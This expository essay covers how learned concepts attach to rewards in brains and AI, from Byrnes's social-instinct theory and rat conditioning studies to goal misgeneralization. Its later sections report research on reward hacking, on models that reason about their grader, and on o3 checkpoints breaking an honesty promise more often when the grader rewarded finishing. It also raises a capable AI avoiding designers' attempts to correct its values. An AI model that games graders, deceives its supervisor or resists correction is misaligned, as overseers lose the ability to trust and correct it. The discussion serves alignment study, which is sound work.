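In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance called Rita saying something about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark would hurt, because people want others to like and admire them. Byrnes thinks this drive comes from a genetically specified circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But his understanding of the remark consists of activity in his cortex, which has learned about Rita, politics and hints over his lifetime, so something has to connect that activity to the circuit.

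Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem. The "symbols" are learned concepts, and grounding them means connecting them to the innate reactions they should produce. As with the mouse that runs from a dark blob, the genome cannot specify the connection neuron by neuron. Knowing the general region would not help much. For example, hearing that Xiu finds you cute involves the same kinds of data as hearing that Fang does, but the two can feel very different. Learning alone does not explain the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that shows when it is wrong, and something has to produce that signal.

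Byrnes accepts that his model may be mistaken and that the cortex may not learn all its concepts from scratch. Carey's view that the concept of an object is probably innate gives this possibility some support.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) defends the same division of the brain using recent atlases of mouse brain cells. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions have the greatest variety of neuron types. Chen and Macosko argue that many copies of a few cell types suit general-purpose learning, whereas innate reactions each need their own specialised cells. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the deep regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or even the experience of social isolation. This is good evidence for dedicated innate circuits, but weaker evidence that the cortex starts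 without concepts, because the number of cell types does not show how the cells are connected at birth.

### Could the genome store examples?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner drew a broad conclusion from the same difficulty. He used the example of designers who want an AI to value trees. Nobody can write a program in advance that finds the AI's concept of a tree and reads off how many trees the AI believes there are.

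Turner argued that the genome cannot specify a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death, family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. It can specify a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eyes arrive along predictable nerves. If he is right, the genome does not hard-code most human values, and they must develop from simpler innate reactions through learning.

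Turner argued that even if concepts end up in similar places in most brains, a location specified by the genome would not explain why people born blind care about other people. They use their brains very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it.

One reader replied that the genome could pick out a concept using examples. It might store the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. It could pick out death as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. The examples would only have to fit the intended concept better than any other concept in that brain, not define it exactly.

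Turner agreed that this was possible in principle, but compared it to an AI safety proposal that sounds plausible but fails when tried. His estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting concepts like these varied between 3 and 8 per cent. He also objected that people have to learn many of the concepts in the examples, so the genome would have to find those first.

Stored examples also bring back Quine's problem. Ten pictures of trees are also pictures of trunks and leaves, so the method works only if the learner already favours whole trees. But the reply suggests that the genome could specify a circuit that recognises some of the occasions when a concept should be active, and the learner's experience would then supply the examples. The genome would not need to specify where the concept is.

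### From a crude detector to a learned concept

Byrnes's solution, set out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised in May 2026), begins with innate detectors in the Steering Subsystem. One responds to simple patterns of shape and movement that spiders tend to produce, so a centipede can set it off and a venomous spider that keeps still may not. When it responds, the person's heart speeds up and they become alert, a state psychologists call physiological arousal. Burnett (2023), in a thesis on mice, describes the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the eyes, as a key region for processing visual threats quickly.

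The detector does not explain why people also become nervous when someone says that there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with the learned circuits that predict innate reactions from a person's thoughts, which he calls short-term predictors. The Steering Subsystem supplies the actual reaction, and each predictor corrects its error. In a simple version, each concept has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of all the concepts that are active. After each occasion, the weight of every active concept changes by

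η × (actual reaction − predicted reaction),

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.2 and a full reaction counts as 1, the weight of "spider" goes from 0 to 0.2 after one spider and reaches about 0.9 after ten.

The prediction can then trigger the reaction even when the detector has nothing to respond to. Because learning finds the concept, the genome doesn't need to specify where the concept is stored. It has to specify only where the prediction goes and which reaction corrects it, and both of these are in the Steering Subsystem, where the wiring is predictable.

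### The spider on the exercise bike

A predictor connects the reaction with whatever the person is thinking about when it occurs, which may have nothing to do with spiders. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. Without some safeguard, they would learn to be nervous about Taylor Swift.

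Byrnes proposes involuntary attention as the safeguard. The detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes and head towards the spider and shifts attention to what the eyes are seeing. That ends the daydream, so the person is thinking about the spider when the predictor learns. The reflex helps the predictor much as joint attention helps a child who hears a new word. Byrnes has since removed the Taylor Swift example, which he considers poorly described and partly wrong, but he still thinks the brain has this problem and solves it.

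A critic objected that attention is not selective enough. Someone who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement is looking at the bike too, but people do not become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first answered that attention moves so fast that the person would mostly be thinking about the spider. He then conceded the point and argued that people do learn a slight fear of the bike, the basement and the lighting, usually too weak to notice. Later encounters with harmless bikes remove the fear of bikes, but seeing spiders on five different bikes would make it obvious.

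The learning rule gives the same result. With η at 0.2, the first spider raises the weights of "spider" and "exercise bike" to 0.2 each. If the person then meets five spiders elsewhere and five exercise bikes without spiders, "spider" rises to 0.74 and "exercise bike" falls to 0.07. This is cross-situational learning, except that the concept is linked to an innate reaction instead of a word.

Repetition can separate two things only if they sometimes occur apart. The predictor could attach to "spider", "many legs" or "sudden movement". Which one it attaches to hardly matters for fear, but it does matter for the machine rewarded for smiles, and attending to a smiling visitor would not help that machine tell the smile from the happiness.

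### When learning stops

Some predictors may need to stop learning. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a prominent object that it sees. In nature this is almost always its mother, but it can be another animal, a boot or a box. Biologists call this filial imprinting, and Byrnes sketches how the same parts could produce it:

1. A crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, responds to anything roughly like a mother.
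2. During those few hours, each response trains a predictor on what the gosling is seeing, so the predictor learns what this particular mother looks like.
3. The learning rate then drops to zero for good.
4. The predictor goes on responding to the mother, and the Steering Subsystem uses its output to reward the gosling for staying near her.

The predictor becomes much more discriminating than the detector that trained it, but it keeps any mistake it learned. On this account, a gosling that has imprinted on a boot cannot correct this by meeting its mother. Byrnes offers the sketch mainly as practice in using his model. He has not read the research on imprinting deeply, and in the comments on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he calls his ideas about geese "casual speculation".

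Designers could treat the smile detector in the same way. They might let the machine see cheerful visitors for a while, then switch off its learning before it saw a photograph. The machine would then keep whatever concept it had formed, which could equally be happiness or smiles.

People need something more flexible than imprinting because they keep meeting new people. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch train a predictor that recognises people. (Newborns' preference for face-like patterns may come from such a detector.) The predictor learns only while the detectors are responding. It still makes predictions at other times, so it can respond to the thought of an absent friend.

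Without this gating, the predictor would lose what it had learned. Suppose a friend is present one in ten times that someone thinks about her. The other nine times, the detectors don't fire, which would count as an error. The weight of the concept "my friend" would settle at around 0.1, and the thought of her would hardly register as the thought of a person. With gating, the weight rises towards 1 and stays there.

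Taken literally, this rule means that the predictor learns only when people are present, so it never learns from an empty room. If the friend usually sits in a green chair, the predictor also gives weight to the chair, and seeing the chair in an empty room does not reduce that weight. Byrnes says that his description is simplified, and a real brain would need some way to learn from the absence of people without forgetting absent friends.

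A predictor that has stopped learning also works only if the same neurons keep representing the same concept. Byrnes thinks they mostly do after early childhood, because adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier.

### Other people's feelings

Recognising people is not enough for caring about them. The Steering Subsystem also needs a signal for how they feel. Byrnes's explanation depends on interoception, the sense of what is going on in one's own body, and on a predictor that learns only while a person is attending to it. For a child who sees a friend smile, it works as follows:

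1. From its own feelings, the child forms a concept of pleasure. The predictor learns that this concept goes with the innate pleasure signal.
2. The child learns that pleasure goes with smiling, in the same way that it learns other facts about the world.
3. The friend appears, and the innate detectors for people trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. It draws attention to the friend and, for a fraction of a second, away from the child's own body.
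4. The friend smiles. This activates the child's concept of smiling, which weakly activates the concept of pleasure, which activates the predictor.
5. A gate in the Steering Subsystem opens only during the reflex, so a signal that passes through it indicates the friend's pleasure and not the child's.

The predictor has to stop learning in the fourth step because the child may not be feeling any pleasure at that moment. Byrnes compares this to reading a novel about a furious character. The reader thinks about rage but feels mild anger at most, so a predictor that learned from novels would gradually lose the connection between the concept and the feeling. Unlike the predictor that recognises people, this one gets both kinds of example, because a child attending to its own body is sometimes pleased and sometimes not.

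Byrnes then suggests how the signal could produce a reward. Roughly,

reward = importance of the person × friend or enemy × pleasure the person seems to feel,

where the middle term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad, so one circuit could produce both compassion and spite. The first term is there because people react more strongly to their boss's feelings than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally.

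A commenter doubted that "I am happy" and "she is happy" have enough in common for this to work. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are also different thoughts, but both use the concept of juggling. If they didn't, people could not apply the same word to both.

Another possibility is that people have innate detectors for each facial expression. Byrnes considers this unlikely to be the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. The detectors in his own account only have to register that someone is there, which they can do from a voice or a touch.

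Studies show that rats sometimes help one another, but these studies don't test this mechanism. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats free trapped rats, but only ones they are friendly towards. Byrnes points out that a simpler circuit could explain such results, for example one that makes the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding.

The mechanism can also convey only feelings for which the Steering Subsystem has its own signal. It cannot convey that a friend is looking at a saxophone, for example, because no innate signal corresponds to saxophones. The method could attach the smile-rewarded machine's reward to "people being happy" only if the machine had an internal signal resembling happiness, had a concept of that signal, and learned that its own state and a visitor's state are the same kind of thing. A smile detector connected directly to the reward provides none of these.

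### How much of this is established

Byrnes says how confident he is in each part of the theory and where in the brain he would look for it.

| Part of the theory | His confidence | His view of the neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Crude innate detectors, including detectors of people | "Rock-solid" in his mind | Superior colliculus and similar areas; exact sites uncertain |
| Short-term predictors | "Rock-solid" in his mind | Mostly in the amygdala, lateral septum and nucleus accumbens; unsure how the teaching signal reaches them |
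| Involuntary attention and changes in learning rate | Feels "pretty good" about it | The chemical messenger acetylcholine is probably involved; details unknown |
| Reading another person's feelings | Feels "pretty good" about it, though the idea is newer | Sites and signals are guesses |
| The circuit for compassion and spite | Speculative, and "oversimplified at best" | Unknown, probably in the hypothalamus |

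Even the claims Byrnes is most confident about go beyond what experiments have shown directly. For example, he is sure that almost all animals have detectors for their own species, because almost all behave differently towards their own kind. Nobody has found the cells that control the social attention reflex. He suggests looking for them by finding an innate face detector and then tracing where its signals go.

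The best-supported parts of the theory are enough to explain how fear attaches to the concept of a spider, but explaining how a person comes to value someone else's happiness also requires the least-supported parts.

### Rewards for thoughts

Most people are upset by the thought of a friend in distress, even if the friend is far away. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that ordinary reinforcement learning would not keep such a reaction going, and he uses another example about a spider to explain why.

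Suppose the innate reward system punishes a learner only when a spider is in view. The value function will at first also give a low value to situations where a spider is near but out of sight, because they resemble situations where it is visible. But those situations bring no punishment, so the value function gradually stops giving them a low value, and the learner can then feel better by closing its eyes when it sees a spider.

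Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because some of the generalization happens upstream of the reward. A short-term predictor responds to the belief that a spider is near, and its output causes a real punishment signal. This signal keeps the value function rating hidden spiders as bad. In the same way, merely thinking about a friend's distress causes a real punishment signal.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* has a more extreme example. A being offers to give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens whom no human will ever meet. Byrnes would refuse even if nobody could find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant to him. An AI whose reward depended only on events outside it would not have this reason to refuse. Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist", and the smile detector is one of them.

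*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes a simpler way for a learner to come to care about others. If it represents its own pain and another's in similar ways, a low value for one will spread to the other, even if the reward is entirely selfish. Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default*, and in summary in *Social drives 1*, that a learned desire lasts only while it helps to predict reward, so a selfish learner's concern will fade as it learns that other people's pain does not hurt it.

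The objection assumes that the learner can tell the two cases apart and keeps learning. A learner that stopped early might keep its concern for others. Byrnes's own proposal also depends on a limit to learning, since without one his predictors would unlearn their response to absent friends.

In the smile-rewarded machine, a predictor placed upstream of the reward could either correct the detector's mistakes or add to them. If the predictor attached to "people being happy", the machine would be rewarded for realising that the visitor reading with a straight face was contented, which the detector had missed. If it attached to "smiles", the machine would be rewarded just for thinking of a smiling photograph.

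If thoughts are rewarded, a learner might also be tempted to think whatever is pleasant. Byrnes replies that people cannot simply decide to believe that Sally is happy when they know she is not, because their senses and knowledge limit what they can think. He admits that people sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs. He thinks the problem is manageable, partly because of details of brain algorithms that he does not want to discuss publicly, so readers cannot check that part of his reasoning.

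Avoiding an unpleasant thought is easier than inventing a pleasant belief. Someone who finds a friend's suffering painful can help the friend or look away. People may also come to see the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy or as not really a person. Byrnes calls these false negatives and gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. There are also false positives, such as concern for the feelings of teddy bears. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists the wrong "moral circle" as one of three ways an AI with such drives could go wrong.

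### Too much learning or too little

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning in a brain-like AGI. One improves its picture of the world, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other changes what it wants by updating the value function, as when a person tries a new activity and enjoys it. He calls this the "sculpting" of desires. An AGI needs the first kind to do useful work, but designers could limit the second.

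Designers might want to limit sculpting, because more of it brings the value function closer to the reward function, including the reward function's mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an AI rewarded for signs of human happiness may learn to force people to show those signs, or to alter people so that they show more of them.

The formula for the smile-rewarded machine shows how this happens. It gives weights to four concepts: smiles, happy people, people being present and the reward signal. If the machine meets only cheerful visitors and learns by the same rule as the short-term predictor, each concept gets a weight of 0.25. A photograph of a smiling face and a contented visitor with a straight face are then worth 0.5 each.

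If the machine now meets both, the photograph brings a reward of 1 and the visitor brings 0. With η at 0.2, their values become 0.7 and 0.3 after one encounter with each, and 0.96 and 0.04 after five. By then the machine predicts its reward much better and has almost stopped valuing happiness that does not show.

Byrnes does not think that standard machine-learning remedies, such as stopping training early, will solve the problem. Stopping early helps keep a model from fitting accidental quirks in its data, but the smile detector's mistakes are systematic. It responds to every smiling photograph in the same way, so more data would not average out the mistakes.

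Stopping the updates leads to the opposite problem, under-sculpting. The machine that stopped after the cheerful visits would value a photograph as much as a contented person, and nothing would correct it. Its values would also depend on the order of its experiences, because seeing a photograph on the first day would have changed the weights. If it later pursued smiles competently in new situations, that would be goal misgeneralization, which researchers have observed in trained systems. Even a machine that had learned to value happiness would have to work out what counted as happiness in unfamiliar situations, with no further reward to guide it.

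Designers might try to avoid the whole process by finding the right concept inside a trained system and giving it a high value directly. Byrnes proposed this in 2023 in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, with "human flourishing" as the concept, but has since become more pessimistic about it. He asks how anyone would know that the neurons they had found represented human flourishing and not a person saying the words "human flourishing". This is Quine's question applied to a pattern of activity instead of a word.

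A sufficiently capable AI might also avoid experiences that would change its values. Byrnes has never smoked, because he does not want to become someone who craves cigarettes. Similarly, a machine that valued happiness and understood its own training might avoid photographs of smiling people so that it would not come to value smiles themselves. But a machine that already valued smiles would have just as much reason to avoid its designers' attempts to correct it.

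Gating is a compromise, because it stops the updates in some situations and allows them in others. The five situations from the original example show how different gates would affect the smile-rewarded machine if it learned to predict every reward in the situations where updates were still allowed.

| When the value function learns | Situations it learns from | Where the weight ends up |
|---|---|---|
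| Always | All five | Entirely on the reward signal |
| Only when a person is present | The cheerful, contented and bored visitors | On smiles and the reward signal, in any proportion |
| Only when a person is present and smiling | The cheerful visitor | On any mixture of the four concepts |

The second gate is the closest to the one Byrnes proposes for recognising people. It removes the photograph and the faulty signal, but happiness still gets no weight, because the contented visitor does not smile and so brings no reward. The third gate also removes that mistake, but leaves the machine with the ambiguity it started with. A gate determines only which of the detector's responses the machine learns from. To favour happiness over smiles, the machine would need a bias towards happiness or a signal that responds to something other than smiles, such as the internal signal Byrnes thinks people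 use.

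## Experiments on what a reward attaches to

Several concepts are usually active when a reward arrives, and Byrnes's theory makes predictions about which of them the learner will credit. Researchers can test such predictions by presenting two candidates at once with a reward or punishment, then presenting each alone to see which one the learner responds to. Psychologists developed this method with rats, and AI researchers now use versions of it on trained systems.

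### Tastes, lights and illness

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxic salt, and gave others electric shocks. Later they offered the rats flavoured water on its own, and plain water with the light and noise.

The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water and took little notice of the light and noise. The shocked rats did the opposite. Both groups had met the same taste, light and noise, so the type of punishment must have determined which of these it attached to.

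These rats were old enough to have learned that bad food causes stomach trouble. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) therefore tested one-day-old rats, using a taste and the texture of a surface. After illness the pups avoided the taste but not the texture, and after shock they avoided the texture but not the taste. One day is very little time to learn such a pattern, so the limit is probably innate.

The cue that animals learn to avoid after an illness also differs between species, in a way that suits how they feed. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral (1971) gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail, which find food by sight, avoided blue water more strongly than sour water.

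Something similar happens with words, since three-year-olds extend a new noun to things of the same shape but a new adjective to things of the same colour or texture. In both cases the type of signal affects which candidates the learner considers. The rats' limit can still leave more than one candidate, because a rat that eats two foods before falling ill has two tastes to choose from. Revusky and Bedarf (1967) found that rats mostly avoid the unfamiliar one, perhaps because they have often eaten the familiar one without becoming ill. Limiting the smile-rewarded machine's reward to facts about people would leave a similar choice, between whether people are smiling and whether they are happy.

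### A second cue with nothing to add

Blocking, which came up earlier as a possible relative of mutual exclusivity, shows that the order of events matters too. Kamin (1969), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained rats to press a lever for food. A frightened rat presses less, so he could measure fear with

suppression ratio = presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in an equal period before it).

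A ratio of 0.5 means that the signal made no difference, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether.

One group of rats first heard a noise followed by a shock 16 times. They then had eight trials in which a light came on with the noise before the shock. A second group had only those eight trials. When Kamin tested the light alone, the ratio was 0.45 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Only the second group feared the light, although both groups had seen it before a shock equally often.

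Kamin's explanation was that animals learn when something surprises them. The first group already expected the shock because of the noise, so the light told them nothing. Rescorla and Wagner (1972) turned this into a rule. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × β × (λ − total V of all the cues present),

where α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the shock or reward, and λ is the strength that the shock or reward can support. This is the same kind of rule as the one for Byrnes's short-term predictors, with αβ in place of the learning rate η.

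If αβ = 0.2 for both cues and λ = 1, the noise has a strength of 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.97, after 16 trials on its own. When the light is added, the two cues can gain only about 0.03 more between them. In the second group, they share the full strength of 1.

| Group | Noise before the light is added | Noise at the end | Light at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first, then both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
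| Both from the start | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The equal shares in the second row depend on the cues being equally noticeable. If the rate is 0.3 for smiles and 0.1 for happiness, and the two always occur together, smiles end up with three quarters of the strength and happiness with one quarter, an effect psychologists call overshadowing.

Blocking could also help the designers. If the machine somehow learned to value happiness first, and happiness fully predicted its reward, smiles would gain no strength during cheerful visits. But this would last only while the prediction was right. The first photograph of a smiling face would bring a reward of 1 when the predicted reward was 0, so with a learning rate of 0.2, smiles would gain a strength of 0.2.

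The rule cannot explain the behavior of Garcia and Koelling's rats without a change, because it gives each cue a single α regardless of the punishment. Taste would need a higher α than light to explain the ill rats, but a lower one to explain the shocked rats. A learner that behaves like a rat needs a separate rate for each pairing of a cue with a consequence, and the experiment with day-old pups suggests that the genome sets at least some of these rates.

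Blocking is also less dependable than textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues (2016) reported 15 experiments with rats and mice in which they failed to find it. The effect may depend on details of the procedure that nobody has fully identified, so designing a machine's training around it would be risky.

### Rewards as messages

The rats in these experiments received shocks from an apparatus, but children receive much of their praise and punishment from people, who are usually trying to communicate something. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil (2019) asked what teachers expect a learner to do with a reward. Teachers might expect the learner to seek as much reward as possible, as in standard reinforcement learning, or they might use rewards to say "yes, like that" and expect the learner to work out the rest.

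The two kinds of teaching differ when a learner retraces its steps. In one task, people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a door without walking through a garden. Suppose a teacher gives 1 point for each step along the path and takes away half a point for each step back. A dog that walks straight to the door in three steps earns 3 points. A dog that takes one step forward, one step back and then walks to the door earns 3.5. Every further detour adds another half point, so a learner that maximizes points should keep going back and forth and never reach the door.

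Across three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people strongly tended to use feedback as communication, rewarding right steps and punishing wrong ones. As a result, people often gave feedback that a learner that only tries to maximise reward could exploit by going round in circles. Someone who understood rewards as reinforcement would avoid creating such loops.

Engineers have made the same mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

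Learners can misread people's choices as well as rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning a reward function from choices cannot distinguish these two cases, because it assumes that people choose whatever is rewarding now. It therefore assigns some reward to things that people want only as a means to something else.

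Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits for an opportunity, passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal, and then has to wait again. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the unpleasant state a value of 5 instead of −1. Under that function, the full cycle averages (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 a step, but staying in the unpleasant state forever averages 5. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 a step, the worst result possible. The conditions are fairly special, since the goal has to be hard to revisit and the means easy to repeat.

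People can also learn a lot from very few punishments if they treat them as examples. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols and colleagues (2016) try to explain why people think many moral rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. Children rarely hear anyone explain this difference. Nichols and colleagues suggest that children infer it from the violations adults point out, using the size principle that helps with Dalmatians and dogs. If a rule also forbade letting something happen, some of the examples should be of people who let it happen.

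In one set of experiments, adults learned unfamiliar rules from a few sample violations. When every offender had actively done the forbidden thing, the adults usually took the rule to cover only actions. When the sample included someone who had merely allowed it to happen, they took the rule to cover more than actions. This shows that such examples could be enough for children to learn moral rules, but not that children actually learn them this way.

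As with the Dalmatians, the inference works only if the learner treats the examples as a fair sample of what the rule covers.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment much like Garcia and Koelling's, but on artificial agents. The agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character moves through computer-generated levels and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rewards were equally consistent with "get the coin" and "get to the end".

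The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. It differs from ordinary failure in a new situation, where a confused agent would have fallen into a pit.

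The reward rule in CoinRun correctly rewarded only coins, so the agent's error came entirely from underdetermination, meaning that the rewards it received in training were consistent with more than one goal. The smile detector has the same problem, and it also rewards the wrong thing.

Other games in the study separated other candidates:

- Agents that had always found cheese in one corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
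- Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line.
- Agents that needed keys to open chests, and earned rewards only for the chests, went on collecting keys when they had more than they could use.

The agents that chose the gem matched by colour, whereas a child who had heard a name for the line would probably have matched by shape. Nobody had built in either preference. The agents with the keys had come to treat a means as an end, much as in the example of Alice's vegetables, although the reward function contained no mistake.

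More varied training largely solved the problem with the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin much less often if they had placed it at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels. A level with the coin in an unusual place helps the agent learn which candidate the reward attaches to, much as hearing a word in a second situation helps a child learn what it refers to.

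### Searching for the levels that matter

Designers can add such levels only if they have thought of the proxy, the unintended goal that usually goes with the reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to find these levels automatically. Their main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursued the proxy as well as possible could still do badly at the true goal.

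In standard training, an agent is trained to get a high average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop with this mouse. But if 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing once the mouse is in use, and heading for the corner loses more than 0.5 on each of them, the same mouse loses more than 0.45 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the proportion of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average. They do not prove that it will happen, because that depends on the learner's biases.

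Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best reward possible on a level and the reward the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse goes after the cheese.

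The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy then does as well as possible on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including the ones it meets after training.

Real training methods only approximate this. In grid-world experiments, agents trained in the standard way learned the wrong goal. Regret-based training was more robust but did not always succeed.

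Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels, but it isn't for the smile-rewarded machine. The adversary would measure regret with the smile detector. A machine that valued happiness would walk away from a photograph of a smiling face and miss a reward of 1, so the adversary would show it more and more photographs until it stopped valuing happiness. A method that looks for situations where a learner misses reward will also find situations where the detector is wrong.

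What a reward attaches to also depends on how long training lasts. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed firmly for the top-left region, taking the cheese if it could do so on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. Stopping early would have left the agent pursuing a proxy, the top-left region. With a faulty reward, longer training can make the result worse, as when the machine rewarded for smiles loses its concern for happiness as training continues.

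### Hints that are right half the time

Reinforcement learning also strengthens tendencies in language models that merely accompany a reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a small model arithmetic problems with four answer options. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The model received a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not that answer matched the hint. In different runs, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

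To find out what each model had learned, the researchers gave it 512 problems, each with two different wrong hints, and checked whether its answers changed with the hint. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or on hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, were hardly affected by the wrong hints.

A simple calculation suggests why the change comes between 25 and 50 per cent. It starts with a model that cannot do the arithmetic and picks an option at random.

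| Hints that are right | Answers that match the hint: rewarded | Other answers: rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 3% |

At 50 per cent, an answer that matches the hint earns a reward three times as often as one that does not, so training makes matching answers more common. A model that learned the arithmetic would earn a reward every time. But following the hint was presumably much easier for a small model to learn, and this one had only 1,600 problems to learn from.

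Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in how common it is after one step of training is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if not, and ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more than average. In the example with 50 per cent accuracy, a quarter of the answers match the hint at first. If one step multiplies the probability of rewarded answers by 1.3 and of the others by 0.9, the share that match the hint rises from 25 to 27.5 per cent. With 25 per cent accuracy it stays at 25.

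The equation does not require the trait to cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues compare this with the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness, which also developed floppy ears. In their experiments, the equation closely accounted for the changes they measured, but it uses measurements from before and after each step, so it cannot forecast which traits a long training run will produce.

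One suggestion is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an unwanted trait appears. Someone must first notice the trait and find a way to measure it. The penalty would work for hints, but for the machine rewarded for smiles it would require detecting smiles without happiness, and designers who could do that could have built a better detector from the start.

### Models that side with their grader

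The reward signal itself was one of the four candidates for the smile-rewarded machine. Language models can form a similar concept because their training text includes a lot about how people train AI. A model is reward-seeking if it reasons about what the process scoring its answers will reward, and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

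Reward-hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. An agent playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward process to seek. In another of Meinke's examples, a model considers writing code that only appears to pass its tests, and decides against it because a grader would probably detect it. That model is reward-seeking, although it does what its designers want.

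This makes reward-seeking hard to detect from behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code, and

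gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

should be positive.

Without the reversal, a model might treat the grader's supposed preferences as evidence of what users like, and follow them to please users. Højmark and colleagues saw this in early trials, and removed the ambiguity by setting the two preferences against each other. They also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

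They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
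|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

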